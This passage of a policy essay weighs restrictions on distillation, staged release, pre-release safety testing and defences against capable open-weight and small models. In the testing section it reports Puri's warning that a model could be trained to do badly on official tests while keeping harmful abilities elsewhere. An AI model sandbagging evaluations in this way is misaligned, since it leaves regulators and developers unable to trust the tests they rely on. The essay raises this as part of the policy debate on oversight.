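Owners of closed models could slow the improvement of small ones by stopping others from training on their outputs. This practice, called distillation, has recently become controversial, according to the Indian Express. Owners can forbid it in their terms, as OpenAI already did when Stanford made Alpaca, and close the accounts of customers who appear to be collecting training data. They can also hide a model's reasoning and show only its final answers. That should make distillation less useful, because small models seem to learn much more from worked reasoning than from answers alone.

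Small-scale distillation is hard to detect. The s1 team collected only about 59,000 answers from Gemini, and a busy company might send that many requests in a day. Collecting hundreds of thousands of long answers is easier to notice, but a determined developer could spread the work over many accounts.

Distillers can also learn from open models. Once DeepSeek published R1, anyone with enough hardware could use it to generate training data, and DeepSeek could not monitor or block them. Limits on closed models would therefore help most with abilities that no open model has yet. A general ban on distillation would be harder to justify, because it would also block useful work such as Kakugo's models for poorly served languages.

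### Staged release and tests

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small group and then widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give defenders time to prepare. It could limit access because the model stayed on computers it controlled.

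Weights can leak even when a developer shares them only with vetted users, as Meta found with LLaMA. It is safer to host the model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable.

*Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers publish a model's weights only if they can show that its risks are manageable, and restrict access to more dangerous models. But one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Delaying the release of a small model adds almost no safety when several close rivals are already online. Staged release is more useful for the first model with a new ability.

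Safety tests also provide limited evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but could not confidently rule out that it might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

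Zhang proposes that testers first write down the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. This would make results easier to compare, since a model that is harmless when a novice has a weekend to use it may be dangerous if a trained team has a year. Small models have more plausible attackers because an attacker needs so little money. Zhang leaves open how much risk a regulator should accept.

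Regulators would also have to ensure that developers test honestly. Meta said it had assessed Muse Glimmer against its own safety framework for open-weight models. But in 2025, *Beyond the Binary* criticised the company for releasing its most advanced open models without publishing such an assessment. Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on official tests but still show its harmful abilities in other settings. He concludes that governments would need a regulator with enough technical staff to keep changing the tests, which would be difficult to set up.

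### Using the delay

New abilities usually appear first in the largest closed models, so defenders have some time before small models acquire them. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 took about four months to match Claude Opus 4.6. If the densing law holds for hacking, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card will take about 18 months to do the same. The four-month delay applies to attackers who can rent computing from a careless host, and the 18-month delay to those who want to work without any provider.

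Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require large developers to assess what would happen if a new ability spread, and to share the results early. Software companies could then use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The companies would also need to get the fixes to users quickly, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

Many useful defences, such as requiring two people to approve large payments, don't depend on AI. Puri suggests teaching people to recognise AI deception, improving incident reporting, and protecting the physical materials an attacker would need. The main advantage of these measures over rules on release is that they work against models people have already downloaded.

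These measures take money and organisation, however. Puri cites surveys in which companies struggled to deal with AI threats because they lacked staff, expertise or a reason to spend the money. AI detectors and watermarks hidden in generated text or images may help with some content, but a person who runs a model at home can leave the watermarks out.

Some threats also favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues note that defending against a new disease may be much harder than causing it, even with better models. Puri makes the same point about vaccines, which governments must produce and distribute to a whole population. For such dangers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict an ability before it spreads. The restrictions would have to begin while only a few companies had the ability, because an 18-month delay is little use if the defence takes five years to build.

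### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of open models argue that they help research, increase competition and reduce dependence on a few large companies. Mark Zuckerberg made part of this case in a post on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. According to The Indian Express, he argued that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data. He wanted the United States to loosen those restrictions and thought that blocking access to foreign open models would not work. Meta would benefit from looser data rules, so he is not neutral. But he is probably right that a ban would be hard to enforce, given how easily people copied LLaMA.

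Evidence on the economic benefits is mostly indirect. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies, but this covers software in general. It also reports that the code-hosting site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. That is a lot of activity, but the figure doesn't measure its economic value or how much of it needed downloadable weights.

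American policy had become more favourable to open-weight models by mid-2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. That July, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models and noted growing White House support for American leadership in them.

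Supporters of restraint are mainly worried about the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* argues that governments should not wait for a catastrophe, because nobody can withdraw the model that makes one possible. According to Zhang, the UK's AISI and, in a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration have recognised that restricting the release of frontier weights is among the strongest safeguards. But neither government has a clear procedure for deciding when to do so. Zhang adds that openness may no longer favour defenders in cyber security, since they have to guard against every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

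The two sides disagree much less about small models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that some of the most downloaded open models are about 400 times larger than others, and argues against judging them all by the same standard. Similarly, the EU exempts most open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations from its documentation rules, and Pilz and colleagues direct most of their proposed oversight at the companies that spend the most on computing. Puri is the main dissenter. He thinks small models need their own policies, but he proposes better tests and defences rather than a ban.

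This agreement depends on small models staying well below the capability level at which the restraint side would object to release. Each year, a model's small size is a weaker guarantee that it falls below that level. If a frontier model is too dangerous to publish today, then by the same reasoning so would be a 30B model that matched it in 2028, even though the EU's compute threshold would probably still put the small model in the more lightly regulated category.
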